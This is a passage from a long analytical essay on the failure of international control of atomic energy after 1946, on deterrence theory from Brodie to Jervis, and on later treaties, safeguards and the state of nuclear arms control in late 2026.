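| Geologists search every country for uranium | The Soviet Union. Foreigners would travel through its territory while the Americans kept their bombs |
| The authority takes over mines and plants | The Soviet Union. It would give up its own programme and have to trust the Americans to disarm later |
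| The authority builds plants in more countries | Any country whose neighbour seized a plant, though the Americans would still have bombs |
| The Americans dispose of their bombs | The United States, if the Soviet Union had a secret programme. The Soviet Union, if the Americans had hidden some bombs |
| **Gromyko's order** | |
| All countries ban the bomb, and the Americans destroy theirs | The United States. Nobody would yet be checking for Soviet plants, and the Soviet army would remain |
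| Countries agree on a system of control | The United States. It would have little left to offer in return for Soviet agreement |

Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, sat on Acheson's committee. According to Wu, he argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior, because it still had large armies while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb. Groves wanted the report to spell out the stages so that Americans could see where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants had not wanted to discuss stages at all, because they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the plan. They added a section on stages only because they expected someone else would write it if they refused.

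But the risks were not equal, because the Americans could reverse most of their concessions. The consultants assured their government that it would be in a "favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, since there would still be plants on American soil. Americans would also still know how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what foreigners had learned about its railways, factories and mines. The American air force had poor information about Soviet targets, so secrecy gave the Soviet Union some protection.

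The Soviet Union would also have lost time by agreeing. It tested a bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Countries would have needed years to negotiate and ratify a charter, survey the world's uranium and take over the mines. If Stalin had stopped his programme in 1946 and waited, the American monopoly could have lasted longer than it did.

The two sides could have tried to alternate their concessions, for example by having the Americans destroy some bombs after the survey and more after the authority took over the mines. This would have been fairer than either proposal. But the United States had so few bombs in 1946 that it could not have disarmed in many small steps, and the last step would still have required great trust.

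### The commission, 1946 to 1952

The commission had twelve members at first, the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada. In July 1946 Gromyko told one of its committees that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. But that autumn the commission's committee of scientists reported that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet representative called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information had come from the Americans and he considered it incomplete.

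On 31 December 1946 the commission sent the Security Council its first report, based largely on the American plan. Ten members of the commission had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. Some later accounts wrongly place the abstention in the Security Council. Baruch and his staff then resigned. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, describes the months since his speech as a debate in name only, in which "neither side budged an inch".

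The Soviet government made small concessions afterwards. In 1947 it agreed to regular inspections of declared plants, but it would not let inspectors stay permanently and offered almost nothing to help find undeclared plants. The other members were drafting rules for finding those plants, including when an inspector would need a court warrant. Ten of them approved a second report in September, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining. In October 1948 the Soviet Union made a larger concession on the order of steps, proposing that the ban and the system of control come into force at the same time. By then the two sides also disagreed widely about ownership and inspection, so settling the order was no longer enough for an agreement.

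In its third report, adopted on 17 May 1948 by nine votes to two, the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. It told states that they would have to share their sovereignty over atomic energy because it could find no other solution. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan on 4 November by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not compel any state to carry it out.

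At the General Assembly's request, the commission kept trying until July 1949, when it suspended its work. Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test that September. Private talks between the five permanent members and Canada ended in January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

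### Why did it fail?

Craig writes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Stalin would not have agreed to international inspection "in a million years". Stalin's actions fit this view. He ordered a much larger bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima and kept it going throughout the negotiations. If he had already decided to have the bomb, better American terms would not have changed the result, although they might have made his refusal harder to defend.

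Craig doesn't think the Americans were willing to give up the bomb either. He quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating would not be enough. In his account, Truman had effectively shelved international control before Baruch spoke, and sent Baruch to the United Nations so that Moscow would take the blame. Other evidence supports this view. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. The navy exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that month, while the commission was meeting. In August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

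Still, this does not show that the American proposal began as a sham. Lilienthal's group worked on it in earnest, and the consultants told their government plainly that its monopoly would end whatever the government did. But they could not commit Truman or the Senate.

Baruch's terms also favoured the United States, and Wu criticises American officials for relying too much on a technical plan and thinking too little about what the Soviets needed. Craig goes further, arguing that because Washington knew the Soviet Union had started a bomb project, accepting the plan would have invited the Security Council to act against Moscow with no veto to stop it. This seems a little too strong, since Baruch wanted to punish violations of a treaty that did not exist yet, and the Soviet Union could have declared its project and handed it over. Stalin would still have had good reason to object to giving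 up the project while the Americans kept their bombs.

But Baruch's changes probably did not cause the failure. The Soviet Union also objected to parts of the plan he had inherited, especially international ownership of mines and factories on its territory, and it kept objecting to them long after he left.

Soviet espionage also hurt the negotiations. In February 1946, while the consultants were at work, an American reporter revealed on the radio that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets. Craig thinks this helped persuade Truman and his advisers that the risk of Soviet cheating was too great. The spying had also made the American offer less valuable. The consultants worried about how much each disclosure would help a rival, and Baruch held back the most sensitive information until the end as a kind of reward. He didn't know that Stalin already had most of what the United States was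 offering, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They may well be right about 1946, but the causes did not all matter equally. Stalin's determination to have the bomb was probably enough by itself, while American reluctance would have been tested only if he had agreed. None of this shows whether Bohr's approach would have worked in 1944, when the Americans did not yet have a bomb to give up and Stalin had not yet seen one destroy a city.

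### Bohr's open letter

Bohr still thought that secrecy was the main problem. On 9 June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations that quoted his wartime memoranda and called for an "open world". He wanted countries to give one another free access to information, including about weapons, and to let people travel and exchange ideas across borders. The consultants had expected shared control to gradually end atomic secrecy. Bohr now argued that openness had to come first, because nobody would trust a system of control without it.

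Bohr's proposal for openness had a clear advantage over the plans of 1946. Countries could open up without deciding who would disarm first, the question that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. But openness, like the earlier plans, would have required unequal sacrifices. Americans already published much about their industry and armed forces, while Stalin relied on secrecy to protect a weaker country and to govern it. He could not have let foreigners and foreign newspapers in freely without changing how he ruled.

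No major government took up Bohr's proposal. North Korea invaded the South sixteen days after he published the letter.

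## Has deterrence made a new order unnecessary?

By the time Bohr wrote his open letter, a few American scholars had been arguing for four years that sovereign states could live with the bomb. They thought governments would avoid atomic war because they feared it. If that is right, fear is enough to keep the peace, and nobody has to solve the problems that Einstein and Baruch could not.

### The Yale group

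In February 1946 the Yale Institute of International Studies circulated a draft of *The Absolute Weapon*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946). Its editor, Bernard Brodie, agreed with the world government movement that there was no defence against the bomb. He cited London's best day of defence against German flying bombs, 28 August 1944, when the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached. If the other four had been atomic bombs, he remarked, the survivors would not have thought much of the record. He also expected other countries to have the bomb within five to ten years.

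Brodie (1946) drew a different conclusion from these facts in *Implications for Military Policy*, his chapter of the published book. Oppenheimer had called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie replied that this holds only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. Otherwise, the aggressor destroys the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own, and even a guaranteed victory would not be worth that loss. Brodie thought it made little difference which side had more bombs. He also argued that retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack, and that a good chance of it, or just the attacker's belief in a good chance, should be enough. He wrote that the American military had so far existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

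Frederick Dunn, who ran the institute, hoped to use the same idea to support international control. He noticed that the closer a treaty comes to eliminating the bomb, the more a country gains by secretly keeping a few. His solution was to ensure that other countries could still retaliate, so that a country that cheated and started a war would gain nothing. He called this powerful medicine and did not want to rely on it alone, so he also recommended inspection and patient diplomacy.

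Brodie did not much mind whether a national or an international force did the retaliating, but he pointed out that a government can do some things on its own, while others require agreement with foreigners. The greatest practical advantage of deterrence is probably that a country can deter its rivals without their consent. Russell and the federalists never found a convincing way to get rival powers to consent to a new authority.

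### Striking second

Deterrence depends on a *second-strike force*, one that can survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. Without it, nuclear weapons can make war more likely. Suppose two countries each keep a hundred bombers on ten airfields. Ten well-aimed bombs could destroy either fleet on the ground. In a crisis, each government has a strong reason to attack first, even if it only wants to be safe, because the other may be about to do the same. This is the state of war that Hobbes described and Russell applied to relations between states.

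Now suppose each country keeps its bombs in submarines that the other can't find. Attacking first no longer protects the attacker, so neither government has to hurry. If one of them receives an alarming report, it can wait to see whether the report is true.

Brodie understood much of this before anyone had such submarines. He wanted to keep the retaliatory force well away from the cities and spread over many large reservations, with its own communications and, where possible, its bombs stored underground. Its commander would need authority to act alone once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since there might be nobody left in Washington to give the order. That authority makes retaliation more believable, but an officer in the middle of a catastrophe might then have to decide whether to start a nuclear exchange.

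Both superpowers took years to build nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned that such an attack might destroy most American bombers at their bases. The first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable until the late 1960s. The peace that people credit to mutual second-strike forces therefore began well before both sides had them. In the 1950s, the United States could probably have destroyed much of the small Soviet long-range force on the ground, but it did not try. A supporter of deterrence can answer, as Brodie would have, that no adviser could promise the president that an attack would destroy every Soviet bomber.

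These forces may not be permanent either. Craig describes a school of strategists who think that better intelligence, new weapons and missile defences might one day let the United States fight and win a nuclear war. If Russia or China came to believe this, the old fear of a surprise attack would return.

### Waltz's case

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, had more faith in deterrence than almost anyone. His *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) distinguishes deterrence from defence. Good defences dissuade an attacker by making an attack hard to carry out, while deterrence relies on the ability to punish the attacker, so a country with a deterrent may have no defences at all.

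Waltz thought nuclear weapons removed several reasons for war. Before 1914, Germany planned to attack France first because it feared fighting France and Russia at once. A country with a secure deterrent doesn't need such an offensive, or extra territory, to feel safe. Conquest also becomes more dangerous as it succeeds, because a nuclear state is most likely to retaliate when it is about to lose something vital. An attacker can therefore pursue only small gains, which are rarely worth the risk. Waltz added that people usually care more about keeping their own land than invaders care about taking it, which makes the defender's threat to retaliate more believable.

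Waltz's best argument is that leaders are less likely to miscalculate about nuclear war than about conventional war. Germany and France both hoped to win in 1914, although they thought their forces were about equal. Japan's plan in 1941 required Germany to beat the Soviet Union and the Americans to lose interest in Asia. Leaders can talk themselves into gambles like these because conventional wars are hard to predict and defeat may be a long way off. In a nuclear war, Waltz wrote, a government is uncertain about "surviving or being annihilated". It doesn't need a good estimate of the damage to see that it should stay out, because the decision would be much the same whether it expected to lose two cities or ten.

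He also thought new inventions would upset this balance less than they had upset earlier balances. The British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships have to fight each other. A better American missile does not make useless the Soviet missiles that survive to be fired, because they don't have to fight it.

Waltz also argued that peace would be safer if nuclear weapons spread slowly to more countries. Most scholars rejected this, but they can still accept what he wrote about the great powers.

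Waltz also attributed the peace after 1945 to bipolarity, the existence of only two great powers. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, an article he published in 1988, contrasts this with 1914, when Germany felt it had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because it could not afford to lose an ally. In 1956, the United States could refuse to support Britain and France over Suez. When there are only two great powers, each also knows which rival to watch.

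Bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived at nearly the same time, so Waltz could not tell from the record how much each had contributed to peace among the great powers. The great powers have still not fought a major war against one another since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which suggests that bipolarity was not essential. This doesn't prove that nuclear weapons were, because memories of the Second World War may also have helped keep the peace, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had more to lose than to gain by fighting. The length of the peace has become better evidence with time. When Waltz wrote in 1981, it was shorter than the 43 years before 1914 in which no two of Europe's great powers fought each other, and it is now nearly twice as long as that period.

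### Jervis and the nuclear revolution

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that secure second-strike forces had broken the connection between victory and safety. In earlier wars a country could protect its people by defeating the enemy's army, but an enemy with such forces can destroy its cities even while losing, so each side's survival depends on the other's restraint.

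Jervis therefore expected that the superpowers would not fight each other and would be careful in crises. Defending the existing division of the world would be easier than changing it, and the exact number of weapons on each side would matter much less than generals and politicians believed. Each side would also benefit if its rival felt secure, because a frightened rival might fire first.

This answers Russell's use of Hobbes more directly than Waltz does. Russell thought that states arm and attack out of fear, and that whatever makes one of them safer endangers the rest. But if a country adds a submarine that is good for retaliation and bad for destroying the enemy's missiles, it becomes safer without making its rival much less safe. Both can then be fairly secure with no authority above them. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney objects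 to calling this a "revolution" and classes deterrence as a reform, because it leaves states and the anarchy between them as they were. Jervis's readers could reply that deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require changing either.

The superpowers did not act as though they believed Jervis. They built tens of thousands of warheads and aimed many of them at each other's weapons. Nuclear weapons have also not prevented smaller wars. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. Brodie had feared that a ruler might use the horror of atomic war to blackmail other countries, as Hitler had used the fear of bombing, and take one weak neighbour after another until a great war became unavoidable. Russia's nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 are uncomfortably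 close to the blackmail he described.

### Three close calls

Waltz's reasons mostly concern leaders who are deciding whether to attack, so they have less force if a war could begin by mistake. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that armed forces are large organisations with rigid routines and interests of their own, and that they will sometimes fail to do what deterrence requires. Some evidence from the Cold War supports his argument.

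On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot, short of power and out of touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, helped to calm him. Another Soviet submarine commander doubted Orlov's story. The submarine surfaced without firing.

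On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command centres falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

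On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He said it was a false alarm, partly because he did not expect the Americans to start a war with only five missiles, but he later admitted that he had never been sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm an attack. But relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

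These episodes do not count equally against deterrence. In 1979 the checks worked, and it would not have mattered much who was on duty, but in 1983 more depended on one man's judgement. *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma* (Diskaya, 2012) argues that Sagan's argument and the history of Cold War crises easily disprove Waltz's case for spreading nuclear weapons. That goes too far, because Waltz could reply that people doubted these alarms because they knew how disastrous a mistake would be. Still, fear cannot make a warning system reliable, and it can make a false alarm more believable.

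A government with secure missile submarines can wait out a doubtful warning of attack. But both superpowers gave up part of that advantage by also keeping land-based missiles that they might have to launch within minutes or lose.

### Waltz's change of mind

Waltz was less confident in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), where he argued that human nature and bad governments could not fully explain why wars keep happening. He wrote that wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them. Diskaya finds this "completely incompatible" with Waltz's 1981 view.

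I think Waltz's views on anarchy and nuclear deterrence can be reconciled, but only by accepting that deterrence might fail. His earlier book argues that anarchy allows wars but does not cause any particular one, so nuclear weapons may make wars rarer without ending anarchy. In 1988 he still held that anarchy explains why war has recurred for thousands of years. But if no authority above states prevents war, deterrence can only make it unlikely. Waltz never showed that fear would work every time, and a small chance of failure matters much more when the weapons might end civilisation.

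Diskaya attributes the change to Waltz's experience of three decades without a major war. In 2009 Waltz said he had come to see nuclear weapons as the best peacekeeping weapons the world had known. *Kenneth Waltz*, a blog post by Arms Control Wonk (2009), calls Waltz's debate with Sagan unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

### Seventy-seven years

No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. How much can anyone learn from that? If the yearly chance of nuclear war is a constant *p*, as in the earlier arithmetic on Russell's second premise, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

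| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none from 1949 to 2026 | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | Over 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which would have made 77 years of peace very unlikely. It does much less to distinguish between the two lower figures. A 1 per cent risk would have produced a peace this long almost half the time, so the record gives little reason to rule it out. A risk of 0.1 per cent would have made the peace only about twice as likely.

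Someone who initially thought the three figures equally likely should now give about 66 per cent to the lowest, 33 per cent to the middle one and 1 per cent to the highest. With those weights, the average chance of a nuclear war in the next century is still about 28 per cent. The exact number depends on the starting guesses, but a long peace is compatible with a serious danger of war.

The real risk has not been constant. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk that year was one in three, and every other year carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war was about 62 per cent. So the danger may have come mostly from a few weeks of crisis. In that case, we can learn very little from the quiet years since about how the next crisis would go.

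Another difficulty is that if any nuclear war would kill everyone, nobody could look back on a record that included one. On that assumption, imagine a thousand worlds with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war and a thousand with a 5 per cent risk. After 77 years, about 926 of the first group and 19 of the second would still have people in them. The people in both groups would see a record without nuclear war, even though those in the second had been very lucky to survive.

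Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some would say that the record is no evidence about the risk, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Others would say that the survivors are probably in one of the safer worlds, since most survivors are in those worlds. This makes the absence of a war that kills everybody hard to interpret, but the problem is smaller for wars that leave survivors. Einstein expected a third of humanity to live through an atomic war, and a small exchange between India and Pakistan would leave billions of people to remember it. The absence of small nuclear wars is therefore ordinary evidence that they are rare.

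### What happens to the 1945 argument?

Of Russell's premises, deterrence most weakens the second, that armed sovereign states will at some point fight another great war. He based it on their past behaviour, but Waltz and Jervis gave good reasons to expect states to behave differently once they could all be destroyed. The long peace fits their view better than the federalists' sense that only a few years were left. But Russell's premise did not say when the war would come, and 77 years of peace cannot show that deterrence will hold through every change of leader and every new weapon.

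Nicholas Wheeler, in *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World*, argues that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for international order. He may be right, but a temporary basis is still worth a great deal if the alternatives are unattainable or dangerous. Even Craig, who favours a world state, accepts that trying to replace the present order might make nuclear war more likely. Russell's fourth premise, that only an international authority with a monopoly of the bomb can prevent a great war, therefore looks wrong over decades, though it is still an open question over centuries.

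Russell's third premise, that a great war with atomic bombs on both sides would end civilised life, still stands. Deterrence depends on something close to it, because governments hold back only as long as they believe the war would be ruinous. They have therefore kept the means of fighting the war he described, and may fight it if deterrence fails.

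## What did states build instead?

Governments that relied on deterrence still wanted fewer countries to have the bomb and a lower risk of accidental war, so from the mid-1950s they began to set up inspections, treaties and limits. The best-known appeal of the period, from Russell and Einstein, also asked for much less than either man had wanted in the 1940s.

### The manifesto and Pugwash

On 9 July 1955, at Caxton Hall in London, Russell read journalists a statement that he had drafted and Einstein had signed in the last days of his life. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini the year before, and the fallout had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat far outside the danger zone. Eleven people signed the statement, now known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, identifies it as the first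 joint declaration against nuclear war by Communist and non-Communist scientists, because one signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a party member.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 repeated Russell's old warning that a ban on the bomb would not survive the outbreak of war, and said that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But its closing resolution only urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. A government could accept this without giving up any weapons, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev more or less did in 1985 when they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

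Scientists from East and West met in London that August. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton lent his summer house at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for a second meeting, which began a long series of Pugwash Conferences. Participants came as private individuals, so they could try out ideas that their governments had not approved. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested that sealed, automatic earthquake detectors could help check a ban on nuclear tests. A few months later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, which were hard to detect.

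### What Russell wanted by 1961

Russell still wanted a world government, but he had changed his mind about how to get one. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, the early, one-sided war he had preferred in the 1940s was no longer possible. By 1958 he said that if the Communists would not agree to disarm, he would rather the West disarmed alone than risk nuclear war, even if Communism then spread over the whole world. He did not expect any Western government to take this advice. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of the one he had sent Marseille ten years earlier, but he reached both by asking which disaster people could recover from.

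Bertrand Russell became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. In September 1961, aged 89, he spent a week in prison for encouraging civil disobedience. In *Has Man a Future?*, published that year, he still thought that a world authority needed irresistible force, with national forces cut to the size of a police force. But with no other route left, he now expected it to come through agreement, which he had once called Utopian, at the end of a long process. He wanted the two sides to begin by admitting that nuclear war would ruin them both, then stop testing, prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and let neutral countries help settle their disputes.

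### The last official plan

The two superpowers were briefly more ambitious than that. On 20 September 1961 their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, issued a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and supply men for a United Nations peace force. They would disarm in stages with time limits, balanced so that no state gained an advantage at any point. An international disarmament organisation would inspect wherever it needed to, and no state could veto its inspections. Clark and Sohn had proposed much the same three years earlier. The General Assembly unanimously welcomed the joint statement.

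McCloy and Zorin reached agreement partly by leaving out a sentence on inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to check the weapons each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed, since a count of scrapped missiles does not reveal how many are hidden. The Soviet government regarded this as spying, and McCloy dropped the sentence but recorded his objection. The two governments had had the same dispute in 1946. Forty days after the agreement, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Each government submitted a draft treaty in 1962, but neither was adopted. Diplomats have kept the phrase "general and complete disarmament" in later treaties, but the two powers have never again endorsed a joint programme for it.

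### Inspectors after all

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed it four years earlier as a bank to which the nuclear powers would hand over some of their fissile material for peaceful use. The bank remained minor, and the agency's main work became *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries own the mines and plants themselves, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had wanted to prevent.

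A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. For each plant, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that amount within a month if the material is ready for use.

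This works well for a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, but less well where plutonium is in liquid or powder form. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. If measurements at a plant that size are accurate to 1 per cent, the records could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen anything. Frequent checks and cameras reduce the problem but do not remove it. The consultants thought no country should own this kind of plant.

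A government can also leave nuclear work undeclared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency had been checking only what Iraq declared. In 1997 its members approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access at short notice and the right to take samples that can reveal undeclared work. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary. If the agency finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

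### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, made safeguards compulsory for most of the world. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

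These promises are very unequal. Inspectors check that the countries without weapons keep their promise. The five promised only to negotiate, with no deadline, and nobody checks whether they do. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

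Nuclear weapons have still spread much less than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil in the 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but they had American protection. Taiwan and South Korea pursued bombs in the 1970s but stopped under American pressure. The treaty probably helped most by easing countries' fear that their neighbours would build bombs, a fear that American guarantees could not entirely remove.

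### Limits between two rivals

American and Soviet negotiators meanwhile tried to make deterrence safer and cheaper.

| Agreement | Main limit on each side | How they checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites, later one | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT interim agreement, 1972 | No additional long-range missile launchers, with some exceptions | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
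| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under special counting rules | Satellites, inspectors and shared data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | The same, with up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 |

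The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wrote deterrence into law. It limited missile defences to keep the United States and the Soviet Union exposed to each other's retaliation. Good defences would have blocked retaliation, and a country that feared losing its deterrent would have built more missiles or fired early.

The SALT agreement of the same year limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Real cuts began in 1987, after Gorbachev decided he could accept foreign inspectors and a smaller force. Some of the largest cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, with no inspections. START I did not require either country to destroy any warheads. Trust between the two governments seems to have done more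 than the treaties to reduce arsenals, though the treaties let each side see what the other was doing.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, about 83 per cent fewer, and Russia and the United States held nine-tenths of them. The remaining warheads are still enough for the war that Russell described.

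### Poison and disease

States have gone further with biological and chemical weapons, banning possession by great and small powers alike under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

The biological treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a germ-weapons laboratory can be small and looks much like one that makes vaccines.

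The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, whose inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but later used sarin against its own people. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that had identified the Syrian air force as responsible.

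Inspection helps, but it does not fully explain why great powers agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons and not nuclear ones. Gas is little use against soldiers with masks, and germs are slow and hard to aim. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, he kept a nuclear arsenal that made them unnecessary. Great powers gave up the weapons they needed least, so these bans are not a very encouraging precedent for banning weapons they rely on.

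### The position in late 2026

New START had been failing for years before it expired on 5 February 2026. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine then left each side relying largely on its own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. In October 2025 Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but no negotiations followed, according to The Korea Herald's *Last US-Russia nuclear treaty ends in 'grave moment' for world*.

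Hours after New START lapsed, Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a modernised treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when reporters asked whether the two countries had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House replied, "Not to my knowledge" (The Straits Times, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). By December there were still no negotiations. Some older arrangements survive. Washington and Moscow have round-the-clock centres that warn each other of certain missile launches, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests extending this system to China.

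The American government wants China in any new treaty. China has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian, according to *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from Portal Obronny. A freeze would lock in that ratio. China also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its small force has to be able to survive an attack, and it relies on concealment to do so. Data that would reassure inspectors would also help an attacker choose targets. Stalin had the same fairly good reason to keep American geologists out of the Soviet Union in 1946.

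On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, and nuclear weapons come last, after fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The presidents repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no limits and no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

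Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear powers made a stronger statement in 2022, and that their own dialogue has produced nothing tangible since 2010. Kimball is right that the 2022 text was stronger. But *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that Xi did not repeat his government's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This omission may mean nothing, or it may be the only notable development there.

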